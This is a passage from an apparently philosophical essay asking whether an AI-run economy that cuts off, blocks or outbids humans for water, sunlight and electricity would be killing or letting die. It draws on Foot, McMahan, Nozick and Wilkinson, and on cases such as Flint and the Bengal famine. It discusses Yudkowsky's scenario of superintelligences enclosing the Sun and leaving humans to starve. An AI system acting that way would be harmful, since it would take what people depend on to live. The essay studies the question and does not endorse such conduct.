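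The resulting law, the State of Israel's *The Dying Patient Law, 2005*, bars doctors from withdrawing continuous treatment when this is liable to cause a terminally ill patient's death, even if the patient is competent. But it lets them decline to renew treatment that comes in cycles, and plan a naturally continuous treatment as a series of cycles, "using appropriate technological means". For a ventilator, the means was a timer that would run for 24 hours at a time, with a light or alarm after 12 hours to remind staff to reset it, according to BioEdge's *Israel's Countdown to Death for the Terminally Ill*.

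The difference between switching off a ventilator and deliberately ignoring its alarm seems too small to matter much morally. But Israeli law doesn't rely on the timer alone. Doctors may let a cycle end only under the provisions for patients who don't want their lives prolonged, and they may consider only the patient's condition, wishes and suffering. They may not let the timer run out in order to give the machine to someone who could make better use of it. The residents want to live, so the law gives the utility no support for letting their water supply lapse.

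Israel also permits doctors not to restart continuous treatment that stopped unintentionally, again subject to the patient's wishes. A similar rule for water would let the utility leave a pump broken after a lightning strike but forbid it to remove a working one. Another provision, which requires doctors to keep a patient alive while a committee considers a dispute about the patient's treatment, could help the residents more. Under an equivalent rule, the utility would have to keep renewing the town's water supply until a court had heard the residents.

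Whether designing for frequent renewal can turn a killing into a letting die depends on what the new waterworks replace. Suppose the residents had no water before, and the utility offers them waterworks that must be renewed every month. It may be giving them less than it could, but when it declines to renew, it doesn't take back any water it had secured for them. Suppose instead that it replaces pumps that would have run for fifty years with the monthly ones. The residents lose decades of protection on the day of the replacement. If scrapping the old pumps and leaving the town dry would have been killing, then scrapping them and letting the replacements lapse is also killing, over a longer period.

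The same reasoning applies to a timer that the manager adds to existing pumps. On Howard-Snyder's way of counting actions, supplying a pump that already has a timer might be a single gift of limited duration. But adding a timer to the pump ten years later is plainly a second act.

People can have good reasons to build machinery that stops unless someone renews it, since they may want an AI-run plant to shut down if they lose control of it. Residents who depend on such a plant for water would be safer if they could renew it themselves, or if it kept running when nobody answered the alarm.

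### Flint and Jackson

Two American cities show how hard it can be to separate neglect from doing harm. In April 2014 Flint, Michigan, a city of about 100,000 people, switched from buying treated water from Detroit to drawing its own from the Flint River. A state-appointed emergency manager was running the city, and the switch was meant to save money until a new pipeline was ready. Detroit's water contained a phosphate that helped keep lead in old pipes from dissolving. Flint's plant did not add any, because state regulators had wrongly advised that the plant could wait to do so.

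The river water corroded Flint's pipes and carried lead into people's homes. The paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha and colleagues found that the share of young children with high levels of lead in their blood rose from 2.4% to 4.9%. At least 12 people died in an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a form of pneumonia. In 2018 Sammy Zahran and colleagues attributed about 80% of the cases to the change of supply. Flint went back to Detroit's water in October 2015.

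Flint pumped corrosive water into people's homes, though we could also describe its mistake as an omission, since its plant left out the phosphate. Similarly, someone who gives an injection with a dirty needle has infected the patient as well as failing to sterilise the needle. Flint is closer to Foot's hospital, which releases lethal fumes while making a useful gas, than to Quinn's furnace. So if the town's manager took the filters for its data centre and kept the pumps running, it could kill the residents by poisoning them, whereas it would only have let them die if it had let the pumps wear out.

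In Jackson, Mississippi, a city of about 150,000, the water system failed mainly for lack of upkeep. The city had lost residents and revenue for decades, and its treatment plants had too few qualified operators. The federal Environmental Protection Agency issued an emergency order in 2020. A freeze in February 2021 left many people without water for weeks. The city then asked the state for $47 million, and the legislature gave it $3 million. The main pumps at the city's largest plant were already out of service when floodwater disrupted treatment there in late August 2022. Much of the city lost running water for days, and residents had to boil their tap water until mid-September.

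A task force appointed by Michigan's governor reported in 2016 that the state's environmental regulators bore primary responsibility for the Flint water crisis. It also blamed the emergency managers and the state health department. In *Guertin v. Michigan* (2019), a federal appeals court let residents sue some of the officials for violating their right to bodily integrity. The state and other defendants later settled for about $626 million. The *Guertin* argument would probably be harder to make against a city that had only failed to repair its pumps, because American courts generally read the Constitution as limiting what governments do to people, not as requiring governments to provide services.

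The criminal cases don't follow the same line. In 2021 prosecutors charged two former Michigan health officials with involuntary manslaughter, mainly for allegedly failing to warn the public about Legionnaires' disease, not for changing the water. The charges never went to trial, because the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that prosecutors had used an invalid grand jury procedure.

Responsibility was spread more widely in Jackson. City leaders blamed the state for withholding money, and state leaders blamed the city for mismanagement. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general criticised the state health department for inconsistent oversight that had obscured the system's problems. That year the agency also found insufficient evidence that the state's environmental department had discriminated against the mostly Black city in funding its water system.

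In November 2022, before anyone had settled who was to blame, the federal government sued Jackson under the Safe Drinking Water Act, and a judge put an outside manager in charge of the water system. Congress provided $600 million for repairs. A supplier that fails to meet the act's safety standards violates it, whether the supplier poisoned the water or neglected the plant. A similar duty to keep the town supplied would bind a manager that merely stopped repairs, even though that counts as letting die on almost every philosophical account.

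## Taking unowned resources that humans would have used

In the cases so far, somebody supplied the resources that the residents lost. People also depend on resources that nobody supplies, such as sunlight, rain and rivers. An AI-run economy could take these without cutting off anyone's aid, breaking a contract or interfering with anyone's property. It might seem to have harmed nobody, and merely to have been the first to make full use of unclaimed resources.

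### Leaving enough for others

In the classic discussion, the *Second Treatise* (1689), Locke asks how anyone can come to own part of a world that God gave to everyone in common. He answers that a person owns his labour, and so comes to own what he mixes it with, at least where he leaves "enough, and as good" for others. If a man takes a long drink from a river, nobody can complain, because a whole river of the same water remains.

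Taking all the sunlight that reaches the Earth would clearly break this condition, but another part of Locke's argument could support the taker. He estimated that ten cultivated acres yield as much as a hundred left wild, so someone who encloses ten acres in effect gives ninety to mankind. He also described uncultivated land in America as waste, although people lived on it. Digital minds could use a similar argument to justify taking a field that feeds a few humans, if its sunlight could run far more minds. Locke forbids taking land that another person has already improved, which would protect the field but not a forest or a fishery.

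Nozick (1974) sets a weaker condition in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Someone who takes an unowned thing gains no permanent right to it if this leaves people who can no longer use it worse off, unless he compensates them. So nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes for the water. The owner of one of several water holes may not do so either if all the others dry up, even through no fault of his. Nor may the owner of the only island in an area order a shipwrecked sailor off it. Nozick thinks this is because the owners' rights never extended that far, not because other people's need overrides them.

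Nozick's condition gives the town less protection from its utility. He describes a researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and will sell it only on his own terms. This leaves sick people no worse off, because they can still get the same chemicals. The same reasoning would apply to a utility that built a power plant from ordinary steel and copper, but not to one that dammed the town's only river.

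### Worse off than what?

Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, objects that Nozick compares the result with too few alternatives. In Cohen's main example, A and B live off land that anyone may use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each gets 100 bushels of wheat a year. A then takes so much of the land that B can't live on the rest, and hires B for 110 bushels. Because A organises the work well, A ends up with 150. B is better off than before, so A has met Nozick's condition. But if B had taken the land first, B might have had the 150. Cohen asks why B should have to accept "first come, first served", especially if B had held back out of regard for A.

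By the same reasoning, an AI system could take all the world's unclaimed land and give people slightly more than they used to get from it. Nozick's condition would allow this even if people had left the land alone to preserve it.

Nozick also compares a whole system of private property with a world in which nobody had ever appropriated anything, and he admits that this sets a low standard. Cohen points out that people whose labour nobody wants to buy may die under such a system, and Nozick can reply that they would have died in the state of nature anyway. In an AI-run economy that reply could apply to nearly everyone, since the Earth supported only a few million people before farming. A narrower comparison, in which only the sunlight had stayed in general use and everything else had gone on as before, protects people much better, because today's 8 billion people would have lived.

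Cohen doesn't think adding more comparisons would repair the condition. Under any economic system, somebody would have been better off under some reasonable alternative, so every system would fail the condition.

Cohen also notes that Nozick simply assumes nobody owns the world to begin with. If everyone owned it jointly, as two people might own a house, one person could forbid another to take land, even if the person objecting would gain from it. Humans could then veto any plan to take their sunlight, but if digital minds were joint owners too, they could veto human farming. Cohen thinks joint ownership would leave people with little real control over their own lives, because they can do almost nothing without using some part of the world.

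Henry George and Hillel Steiner instead hold that everyone is entitled to an equally valuable share of natural resources, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism*. This could be fatal to humans if digital minds also received shares. At the 17 watts per mind assumed for the town, the Sun's whole output would run about 2 × 10²⁵ minds. If that many existed, an equal share would be about 17 watts, while a human body uses about 100.

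The encyclopedia gives a reason to doubt that newcomers can always demand an equal share. If someone has cultivated two-thirds of an island and left plenty for a second person to live on, the second person doesn't seem entitled to half when she arrives. On Earth, digital minds would be the newcomers. Some libertarians hold that everyone must have access to an adequate share of natural resources. That would be better for humans than equal shares, because an adequate share doesn't shrink each time someone copies a digital mind, although there might eventually be too few resources for everyone to have an adequate share.

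### The sunlight case

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development argue that superintelligent AI would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replies in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He imagines collectors that surround the Sun and capture all its light. The share that would otherwise reach the Earth is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as its orbit:

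πr² ÷ 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where r is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, both in metres. Leaving a gap for the Earth would therefore cost about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the energy. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Yudkowsky observes that Arnault will not give you $77 just because he is rich. He doubts that people could buy the light either. They would have to use it to make something worth more to the superintelligence than anything it could make with the same light.

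Yudkowsky is predicting what minds that don't care about humans would do, not arguing that they would be entitled to do it. In the main reply, critics accept his arithmetic but dispute that AIs would be indifferent to humans. According to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that AI systems will plausibly be at least somewhat nice to humans, much as humans are to animals.

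If so, it matters a great deal that sparing humans would take so little energy. An AI system that cared enough to spend a trillionth of the Sun's output on humans wouldn't leave the gap, which would take about 450 times as much. But a trillionth is still 48 kilowatts for each of 8 billion people. If crops grown under lamps turned 1% of that into food, each person would get 480 watts of food energy, nearly five times what a body needs. A commenter in the same discussion answers that competition between AI systems would probably wear away such slight concern. Yudkowsky is right that the size of the solar system doesn't protect anyone by itself, but it is much less certain whether AI systems would care even slightly.

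The case against taking the light is much stronger because leaving it for humans would require so little sacrifice. Even people who think we owe strangers very little would expect a man with $170 billion to give up $77 to save lives. So whoever built the collectors would probably be doing something very wrong, even if blocking the light counted only as letting people die.

A total utilitarian might disagree, because even a tiny share of the Sun's output is an enormous amount of energy. The Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, or 22 megawatts per person. One person's share could run about 1.3 million digital minds at 17 watts each, compared with 120 for a resident's share of the town's electricity. Running that many minds might justify letting people die, so it still matters whether blocking the light would be killing.

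### Whether blocking the light is killing

Solar collectors inside the Earth's orbit would absorb sunlight and give off most of the energy as infrared. The Earth would still receive heat, but crops can't grow on infrared, so people would starve.

The builder of the collectors does more than decline to share sunlight, though Yudkowsky's word "sparing" can suggest otherwise. People can decline to share only what they already have, and this light was reaching the fields before the collectors blocked it. "Declining to share" would be more accurate if the collectors had surrounded a star for centuries before people settled in their shade. A builder who refused to open a gap for those settlers would be letting them die.

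On the usual reading of Foot, sunlight was an obstacle to starvation, so blocking it only allows people to starve. That is hard to believe, just as it is hard to believe that someone who sucked the oxygen out of an occupied house only allowed the occupants to suffocate. Foot also remarks that a child can depend on its parents without being in jeopardy. This suggests that blocking the light is killing, since people who depend on the Sun aren't in jeopardy either. Woollard's reading of Foot supports the same conclusion. Her paper *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* treats a harmful sequence as independent of an agent when he matters to it only because he failed to maintain something that would have prevented the harm. The builder was never maintaining the sunlight, so his role doesn't fit that description. Even on the usual reading, a builder whose collectors overheated the Earth would not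 merely be letting people die, because he would be starting a new fatal sequence, as the lethal fumes do in the hospital case.

McMahan's rule gives the clearest answer, which is that anyone who blocks the sunlight kills the people who starve as a result. No agent provided the sunlight, so nobody can claim a provider's freedom to withdraw it. Who owns the collectors and how much good their owner does with the energy make no difference.

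But the rule seems to count too many people as killers. Suppose two travellers are heading for an unowned water hole that holds only enough for one. The first to arrive drinks it all, and the second dies of thirst. The first traveller didn't provide the water, so McMahan's rule seems to imply that he killed the second, though most people would say he only let the second die. To avoid this, McMahan would have to say that water isn't a barrier until someone has begun to rely on it. He can't just say that the water wasn't yet protecting the second traveller, because his rule makes that exception only for people who provided the barrier. The revised rule would still cover sunlight, because people already rely on it to grow food.

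Woollard's own account requires more argument, because it usually treats whether a barrier belongs to the victim as important. If an unowned rock happens to shield someone from a boulder, a person who removes the rock seems only to allow the harm. To show that blocking sunlight is killing, Woollard would need to show that people have a claim to the light that doesn't rest on need. The claim might rest on the fact that everyone takes sunlight for granted, as they do the oxygen in a house. Blair's objection applies here, since people might stop taking sunlight for granted if AI systems regularly enclosed stars. A claim based on generations of living and farming under the Sun seems more secure. Nozick's condition can add that the builder has no competing right to the light that would defeat this claim.

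The builder might block the Sun but light the fields with lamps. If the lamps worked as well, Nozick's condition would allow this as compensation. But people who had relied on light that nobody controlled would now depend on light that the builder could switch off, and McMahan's rule would count the builder as its provider. If the builder later turned off the lamps, it would complete a killing that began when it blocked the Sun, much like the utility that scraps good pumps and lets their replacements lapse.

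### Resources people would have used later

Suppose an AI-run economy mines an asteroid that humans would have reached in fifty years. They would have used its metal to keep a colony alive, and without it the colony fails and people die. It is much harder to call the mining killing, because it took nothing that anyone was using.

Nozick discusses a similar case, in which someone finds a substance in a remote place, discovers that it treats a disease, and takes all of it. This makes nobody worse off if nobody else would have found it. But as time passes, it becomes more likely that someone else would have, and Nozick suggests that the finder's rights might shrink accordingly. He justifies time limits on patents in a similar way. If the same reasoning applies to the asteroid, the AI-run economy could use the metal freely for fifty years and would then owe humans something for it. But it is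 hard to know when humans would have reached the asteroid. If they could have done so only with the help of the same AI systems, the mining may not have made them worse off.

Even if humans had a claim to compensation after fifty years, ignoring it would not be killing. Nobody was relying on the metal when it was mined, so it was not yet protecting anyone. The colonists might have needed it later, but Woollard doesn't think need makes a thing belong to someone. Whoever mined the asteroid would at most let them die by refusing to share the metal.

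But people can rely on a resource before they use it. Suppose a town has never drunk from a certain underground lake, but has built only small reservoirs because it expects to use the lake in a drought. If an AI system drains the lake in a wet year and the residents die in the next drought, the system seems to have killed them. This resembles removing a skydiver's parachute before the jump. Similarly, a coastal town might stop building sea walls because it plans to move to empty land inland. If someone else then takes that land, it may be too late to build the walls.

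Whether taking a resource counts as killing or letting die seems to depend on whether people have arranged their lives around it, rather than on whether they are consuming it at the moment. Children not yet born when someone takes the resource should also be protected, since they will be born into a community that already depends on it. Otherwise, someone who used collectors to dim the Sun slowly over a century would wrong almost nobody.

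### Rivers, windows and space

Water law protects existing users of a resource that nobody made in two ways. In England and the eastern United States, people who own land along a river have traditionally shared its water, each making reasonable use of it. In much of the western United States, whoever first put the water to beneficial use has priority, and the most recent users lose their supply first in a drought. Colorado's supreme court defended this rule in *Coffin v. Left Hand Ditch Co.* (1882), siding with a company that had carried water into another valley over later users who owned land beside the stream.

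If the western rule applied to sunlight, it would strongly favor humans, who have been using sunlight for far longer than any AI system. A rule of reasonable use would favor them less, since it might allow digital minds a large share. But the western rule would also let an AI system keep an asteroid it reached first.

American law has sometimes protected water that people had not begun to use. An 1888 agreement created the Fort Belknap reservation in Montana for Native Americans, and settlers later diverted the river upstream. In *Winters v. United States* (1908), the Supreme Court held that the agreement had implicitly reserved water for the reservation. In later cases, courts took such reservations' future needs into account. Governments could reserve land, minerals or orbits for humans in the same way, if they did so before AI systems had a claim to them.

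The English right to light comes closer to the sunlight case. Under the Prescription Act 1832, an owner whose building has received light through its windows for twenty years can acquire a right to keep that light, unless they had it by written consent. The right normally covers only enough light for ordinary use of the building. In *Allen v. Greenwood* (1979), however, the Court of Appeal protected the extra light that a greenhouse needed for growing plants, because its owners had grown plants there for more than twenty years. The right doesn't extend to open land, so it wouldn't protect crops in a field.

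American courts have generally refused to recognise a legal claim to sunlight merely because someone has long used it. In 1959 a Florida court let the Fontainebleau Hotel in Miami Beach build a fourteen-storey extension that would shade the neighbouring hotel's swimming pool. That ruling is a poor guide to a case in which people would starve.

The main rule for space is Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, under which outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, "is not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. This protects existing users only indirectly. A country could not come to own the Sun by surrounding it with collectors, so it could not defend blocking the light by saying that it was only withholding what it owned. Locke describes a similar restriction on English common land, which nobody could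 enclose without the other commoners' consent because the law had left it common by agreement.

The Outer Space Treaty doesn't clearly forbid collecting sunlight or mining asteroids. Since 2015 American law has let US citizens own the resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg and Japan have passed similar laws. If collecting sunlight darkened the Earth, people there could make a stronger complaint under Article IX, which requires countries to act in space with "due regard" for one another's interests. Countries are also responsible for what their companies do in space. But the treaty binds only countries, so it wouldn't cover an AI-run economy that no country controlled.

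## Outbidding humans in markets

An AI-run economy could starve people without taking anything they already use or own, by outbidding them for the things they need to buy. Collectors that block the Sun, by contrast, deprive people of light they are already using.

Suppose the town's residents buy their electricity by the month. They have a million dollars a month to spend on it, and a megawatt costs $50,000, so they can just afford the 20 megawatts they need. Then firms that run digital minds start bidding for the same electricity and push the price up to $80,000. The town can now buy only

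$1,000,000 ÷ $80,000 = 12.5 megawatts.

The missing 7.5 megawatts kept 3,750 people alive. If the residents share the remaining power equally, each gets 1.25 kilowatts instead of 2. If they buy separately, the richer ones stay warm and the poorest freeze. The firms run 450,000 digital minds on the 7.5 megawatts. The firms haven't taken anything the town owned, and the residents still have their million dollars.

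The firms can afford the higher price because each mind uses so little power. At 17 watts per mind, a megawatt runs about 60,000 minds, so even at $80,000 per megawatt per month, the power for one mind costs $1.33 a month, compared with $160 for a resident. A firm that makes $2 a month from each mind before paying for power could bid up to $120,000 per megawatt, and at that price the town could afford little more than 8 megawatts.

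### When wages fall as well

The residents' income might also fall if wages drop towards the cost of running a machine, as Shulman and Bostrom think they could. Suppose a digital mind that can do a resident's job costs $20 a month in hardware and power. A resident who worked for the same pay could cover only an eighth of her electricity bill, with nothing left for food.

Economists often reply that people would still have a comparative advantage in something. A worker who is worse than a machine at every task can still gain from trade by doing what she is least bad at, because the machine's time is better spent on other tasks. But this guarantees her only some wage, which may be too low to live on. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in some farm work after the tractor arrived, but in most places that work no longer paid for their feed. The United States had more than 20 million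 horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a similar outcome for people as a tail risk. It might become "thermodynamically efficient" to replace humans even where they have a comparative advantage, presumably because the energy that keeps a worker alive would produce more if it ran machines.

### The case that nobody is wronged

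John Stuart Mill wrote that society gives "disappointed competitors" no right, legal or moral, to be spared the suffering that comes from losing. Judith Jarvis Thomson later imagined someone inventing a cheap way to make lace by machine the day before a rival takes a cupboardful of handmade lace to market. The rival's lace loses much of its value, but the inventor hasn't touched it and seems to violate no right. Ronald Dworkin compared people to swimmers in separate lanes, each of whom may swim his own race even though someone else will lose. The legal scholar Nicolas Cornell observes in *Competition Wrongs* that a competitor with a better product or price isn't accountable to those it drives out of business, however grave their losses.

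Economists distinguish direct damage from effects that work through prices, which they call *pecuniary externalities*. Endörfer (2021), in *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?*, compares a drug company that dumps waste in a river, damaging the livers of villagers downstream, with a firm that sells cheap pears beside Ann's apple stand and takes all her customers. The drug company makes too much of its product because it doesn't pay for the damage. The pear seller causes no such inefficiency, since in a competitive market what some people lose from a price change, others gain. In the town, for example, the owners of the power plant collect an extra $600,000 a month.

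A general ban on outbidding people would also be absurd. Discussing antitrust law in *Out of Market, Out of Mind*, Kaplow (2026) points out that any shift in supply or demand moves resources away from some other use. A hospital that buys steel, for example, leaves less for everyone else.

Some people go further and accept that a whole group may decline through peaceful trade. Britain had about 240,000 handloom weavers in the 1820s and fewer than 50,000 by 1850, and few would say that the owners of power looms had wiped them out. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that we should care less whether future robots share our values than whether they obey the same laws as us. If they respected our property and contracts, perhaps we could not complain about becoming a small part of the economy, or even about dying out. But the weavers' trade died out mostly because their children took up other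 work, so it is a poor precedent for an economy in which machines can do all the other work more cheaply too.

Mill's view supports the bidders less than the famous passage suggests. Saunders argues in *J.S. Mill and Market Harms* that Mill regarded losses from competition as real harms, which society may prevent but usually shouldn't, because competition does more good than harm. Mill also thought that society should "insure every individual belonging to it against the extreme of want", and even that the law could limit how many children people had, partly because more workers would mean lower wages. If lower wages are a legitimate reason to limit human births, they are a much better reason to limit the copying of digital workers, which could happen in minutes.

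### The case against

In *Market Harms and Market Benefits*, Wilkinson (2022) uses Thomson's term *market harm* for a harm someone causes through a transaction that changes the prices or goods available to the victim. He thinks common examples such as the lace and the swimming race are unusually innocent, because little is at stake, the winner gains about as much as the loser loses, and the loser was trying to do the same to the winner. When rich buyers raise the price of a staple food, poor people may lose far more than the rich gain, and they could not have done the same to the rich.

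The stakes in the town differ from those in the swimming race, and the residents could hardly have outbid the firms. But the firms' gain might be as large as the residents' loss, or larger, if the 450,000 digital lives have much moral weight. So Wilkinson's argument is stronger when a firm wants the electricity for profit than when it wants to keep existing minds running.

He also estimates how much one purchase costs other buyers. If someone spends an amount *S* on a good, the higher price transfers roughly

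*S* ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

from the other buyers to the producers. The elasticities are the percentages by which sellers increase production, and buyers cut their purchases, when the price rises by 1%. For quinoa, with estimates of 0.43 and 0.29, spending $10 costs other buyers about $13.90. Electricity could be much worse over a single winter, because nobody can build a power station in that time and people can't do without heat. If both elasticities were 0.1, every $10 that a firm spent would cost other buyers $50. (The formula works only for purchases that are small compared with the market.)

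Friedrich Hayek argued that people who have profited from the market are morally obliged to accept its results when they lose out. Wilkinson answers a similar argument by pointing out that poor people don't freely choose to buy staple foods, since their only alternative is to go hungry. The residents can't opt out of buying heat either.

Wilkinson asks little of ordinary buyers. He argues that a shopper who likes wheat and quinoa equally should buy quinoa, because poor farmers grow it and richer people eat it. A firm whose digital minds will end without electricity is not similarly indifferent about what it buys. Wilkinson also holds that it is clearly impermissible to drive up the price of food knowing that this will starve people, as he thinks speculators have done. The same judgment would apply to a firm that bought the town's electricity to resell it in a cold spell.

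Endörfer attacks the defence based on efficiency. Suppose Alice enjoys breaking legs and would pay $50 to break Bob's, while Bob would pay $60 to keep them whole. If Bob pays her $51 to leave him alone, both are better off than if she had broken them, so the bargain is efficient. Yet the state should obviously protect Bob without making him pay. Pareto efficiency doesn't rule out starvation either. An allocation is Pareto-efficient if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off, and keeping 3,750 residents warm would leave the firms worse off.

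In *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities*, Kogelmann and Carroll (2024) reply that losing out doesn't by itself count as the kind of harm that justifies state interference. If Taylor Swift retired, millions of fans would be miserable, but that gives the state no reason to make her perform. Ann can't have a right to be free from competition either, because everyone else would then have the same right and her own stand would violate it. The residents also can't have a right to pay only $50,000 a megawatt, since a family that moved to town and bought a heater might violate it. They add that if Ann has a right to a job, the state, not the pear seller, has to provide it.

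This is a good defence of the pear seller, but it assumes that Ann can normally find other work. In an economy where machines do nearly everything, most people might be unable to find any. The state might also be unable to help if it depended on the firms for its revenue or let the same AI systems manage its budget.

Kogelmann and Carroll also note that high prices attract new suppliers. Quinoa rose from 25 cents a pound in 2000 to about $4, then fell to about 60 cents by the end of 2014 as more farmers grew it. High electricity prices should likewise lead firms to build power plants, but that takes years, and the residents may have only days. Demand for quinoa is also limited, while firms could keep copying digital minds as long as each copy earned more than it cost to run. The new plants might therefore bring the residents little relief.

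### Are subsidies and tariffs killing people?

A 2003 *New York Times* editorial said that American cotton subsidies were killing farmers in Burkina Faso. In *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?*, Barry and Øverland ask whether such charges could be literally true. They note that people may use proportionate force to stop a killer, so if subsidies kill, poor countries might be entitled to use force against rich ones.

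Two thought experiments, *Subsidy* and *Tariff*, involve countries called Rich and Poor. Continued food exports from Poor would help its most deprived people. In *Subsidy*, Rich pays its own farmers, and Poor's farmers struggle to compete. In *Tariff*, Rich taxes food from Poor. In both cases, trade shrinks and many people in Poor die of poverty.

Barry and Øverland argue that the policy doesn't count as killing just because these people would have lived without it. Rich countries also improve their roads with money that could have saved hundreds of lives abroad, and few people call that killing. Rich would clearly kill people in Poor if it bombed their infrastructure or poisoned the fish they eat, and would clearly only let them die if they lived on Venus and it failed to send help. Subsidies and tariffs fit neither description. Rich does something, but no complete causal process connects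 its action to the deaths. Instead, it prevents trade that would have prevented them. Barry and Øverland therefore say that Rich *enables* the deaths, by which they mean a third kind of act between doing and allowing.

To show that this makes a moral difference, they imagine two poor countries. Under free trade, 10,000 people die of poverty in Poor I and 1,000 in Poor II. Subsidies for Poor I's producers would save all 10,000 but double the deaths in Poor II.

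| | Deaths in Poor I | Deaths in Poor II | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Subsidies for Poor I | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

They think we should plausibly pay the subsidies, although very few people would accept killing 1,000 people to save 10,000. They are slightly less sure about using a tariff to get the same result, because a tariff hinders some people instead of helping others, but they think it would still be permissible.

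The example supports their view but doesn't quite prove it. Many people would turn a runaway trolley onto one person to save five, and still consider that killing. Someone could therefore approve of the subsidies and still say that the subsidies kill people in Poor II.

In the town, the firms' bids prevent a sale that would have kept people warm, so Barry and Øverland's reasoning suggests that the firms enable the deaths. Quinn's test seems to make the firms killers, since something they did leaves the residents without electricity. But the test would also make a killer of a shopper who buys the last loaf before a starving man reaches the shop, which is hard to believe. On Woollard's account, the firms only let the residents die, because next month's electricity wouldn't belong to the residents until they paid for it.

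Classifying the firms' conduct as enabling would give the residents little protection when far more digital minds stand to benefit. If it is right to let 1,000 more people die in Poor II to save 10,000 in Poor I, it is hard to see why 3,750 residents should outweigh 450,000 digital minds that already exist and matter as much as people do. The residents have a better case if the firms only want to make more money. Barry and Øverland think the crucial question about subsidies is how much a country would lose by giving them up, and they suspect it would lose much less than governments usually claim.

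### Giving rise to cost

Barry and Øverland think an enabler usually "gives rise to cost". In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry (2019) suggests testing whether someone does so by imagining that person removed from the scene. If an innocent person would then escape the deprivation, the removed person gives rise to cost. The victim can say to that person, "I would be doing just fine if you were not around."

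The residents can say this to the firms, because without the firms electricity would still cost $50,000 a megawatt. They can't say it to the plant's owners, even if the owners charge too much, because without them there would be no electricity at all. Workers usually can't say it to an employer who pays starvation wages either. Barry thinks people who exploit others typically don't give rise to cost, because they offer a way out of a need they didn't create. He still thinks it is wrong to exploit people when one ought to help them for nothing.

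But the digital minds can make the same complaint about the residents, since without the town, electricity would be cheaper and more minds could run. The idea doesn't distinguish between people who were already there and newcomers who want what they have. To favour the residents, we would have to add that newcomers bear more responsibility for the competition, or that the residents had built their lives around the supply. Minds that nobody has yet created have no complaint, because even without the residents they would still not exist.

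### Pogge's test

The philosopher Thomas Pogge set a much stricter standard for economic rules. He holds that we contribute to harming the poor when we help impose rules that foreseeably leave many people without what human rights require, if a feasible change to the rules would avoid this. A change counts as feasible even if powerful countries refuse to make it.

Barry and Øverland test this idea by supposing that Rich and Poor can choose among four schemes:

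| Scheme | Deaths from poverty in Poor each year |
|---|---|
| No trade | 10,000 |
| Trade roughly on present rules | 8,000 |
| Free trade | 6,000 |
| Trade designed to help Poor | 2,000 |

If the countries don't trade, 10,000 people die. Free trade would reduce the deaths to 6,000, and the best scheme would reduce them to 2,000. Pogge's test therefore implies that under free trade, Rich contributes to the 4,000 deaths that the best scheme would have prevented. If Rich refuses to trade at all, it contributes to no deaths, because it has imposed no arrangement on the people who die. If contributing in this sense were as serious as killing, Rich would have to choose no trade over free trade, which would be perverse. Barry and Øverland add that Rich may still be acting wrongly if it uses its bargaining power to avoid the best scheme.

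This objection seems sound when the two sides could live apart. It is weaker in the town, where the residents and the digital minds need the same electricity and neither can leave the other alone. Any rule for dividing the electricity, including sale to the highest bidder, depends on someone to enforce it. If a feasible rule would keep everyone alive, it seems reasonable to ask those who enforce the present one why they haven't changed it, and we can ask this without calling them killers.

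### The Bengal famine

About three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943 and the epidemics that came with it. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that the province had not been especially short of food. He calculated that the supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine.

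In Sen's account, the war changed who could afford food. The authorities spent heavily on troops, airfields and factories, and paid for much of this by creating money. Incomes rose in Calcutta, where workers in important industries could also buy subsidised rice. The wholesale price of rice there rose from about 13 or 14 rupees a maund (37 kilograms) in December 1942 to more than 30 the following May. Farm labourers' wages rose far less, so workers with wartime incomes outbid them for rice. Labourers and fishermen starved in large numbers, while peasants who grew their own rice and sharecroppers paid in rice did better. Wilkinson describes 1943 as a record year for Bengal's rice, but that crop came in only at the end of the year, after people had already starved.

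Other scholars think Sen underestimated the shortage. Peter Bowbrick argued that he had relied on poor crop statistics. The historian Mark Tauger used records from rice research stations to argue that a fungal disease had destroyed much of the 1942 winter crop. A cyclone had also struck that October, and Japan's conquest of Burma had cut off imports. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda concluded that there was a real shortfall, and that the government didn't make up for it because it put the war first. Sen's critics are probably right that food was scarcer than the official figures showed, but a shortage doesn't explain why labourers starved while office workers in Calcutta ate.

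If Sen is right, the labourers starved largely because other people had more money to spend. If his critics are right, some people would have gone short anyway, and prices helped determine who. Either way, no one had to take the labourers' property. Sen ended his book by writing that starvation deaths "can reflect legality with a vengeance". Britain rationed its own food at controlled prices during the same war, so the authorities knew they didn't have to leave food distribution to the market.

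### Data centres and household bills

Data centres have already raised what some households pay for electricity. PJM runs the grid for about 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 American states. It holds auctions that pay power plants in advance to be available, and utilities pass the cost on to their customers. The auction price was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024. It rose to $269.92 the next year and $329.17 the year after. The market's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost for 2025–26 to existing and planned data centres. The Pew Research Center reported that this would add about $16 a month to the average household bill in Ohio and $18 in western Maryland.

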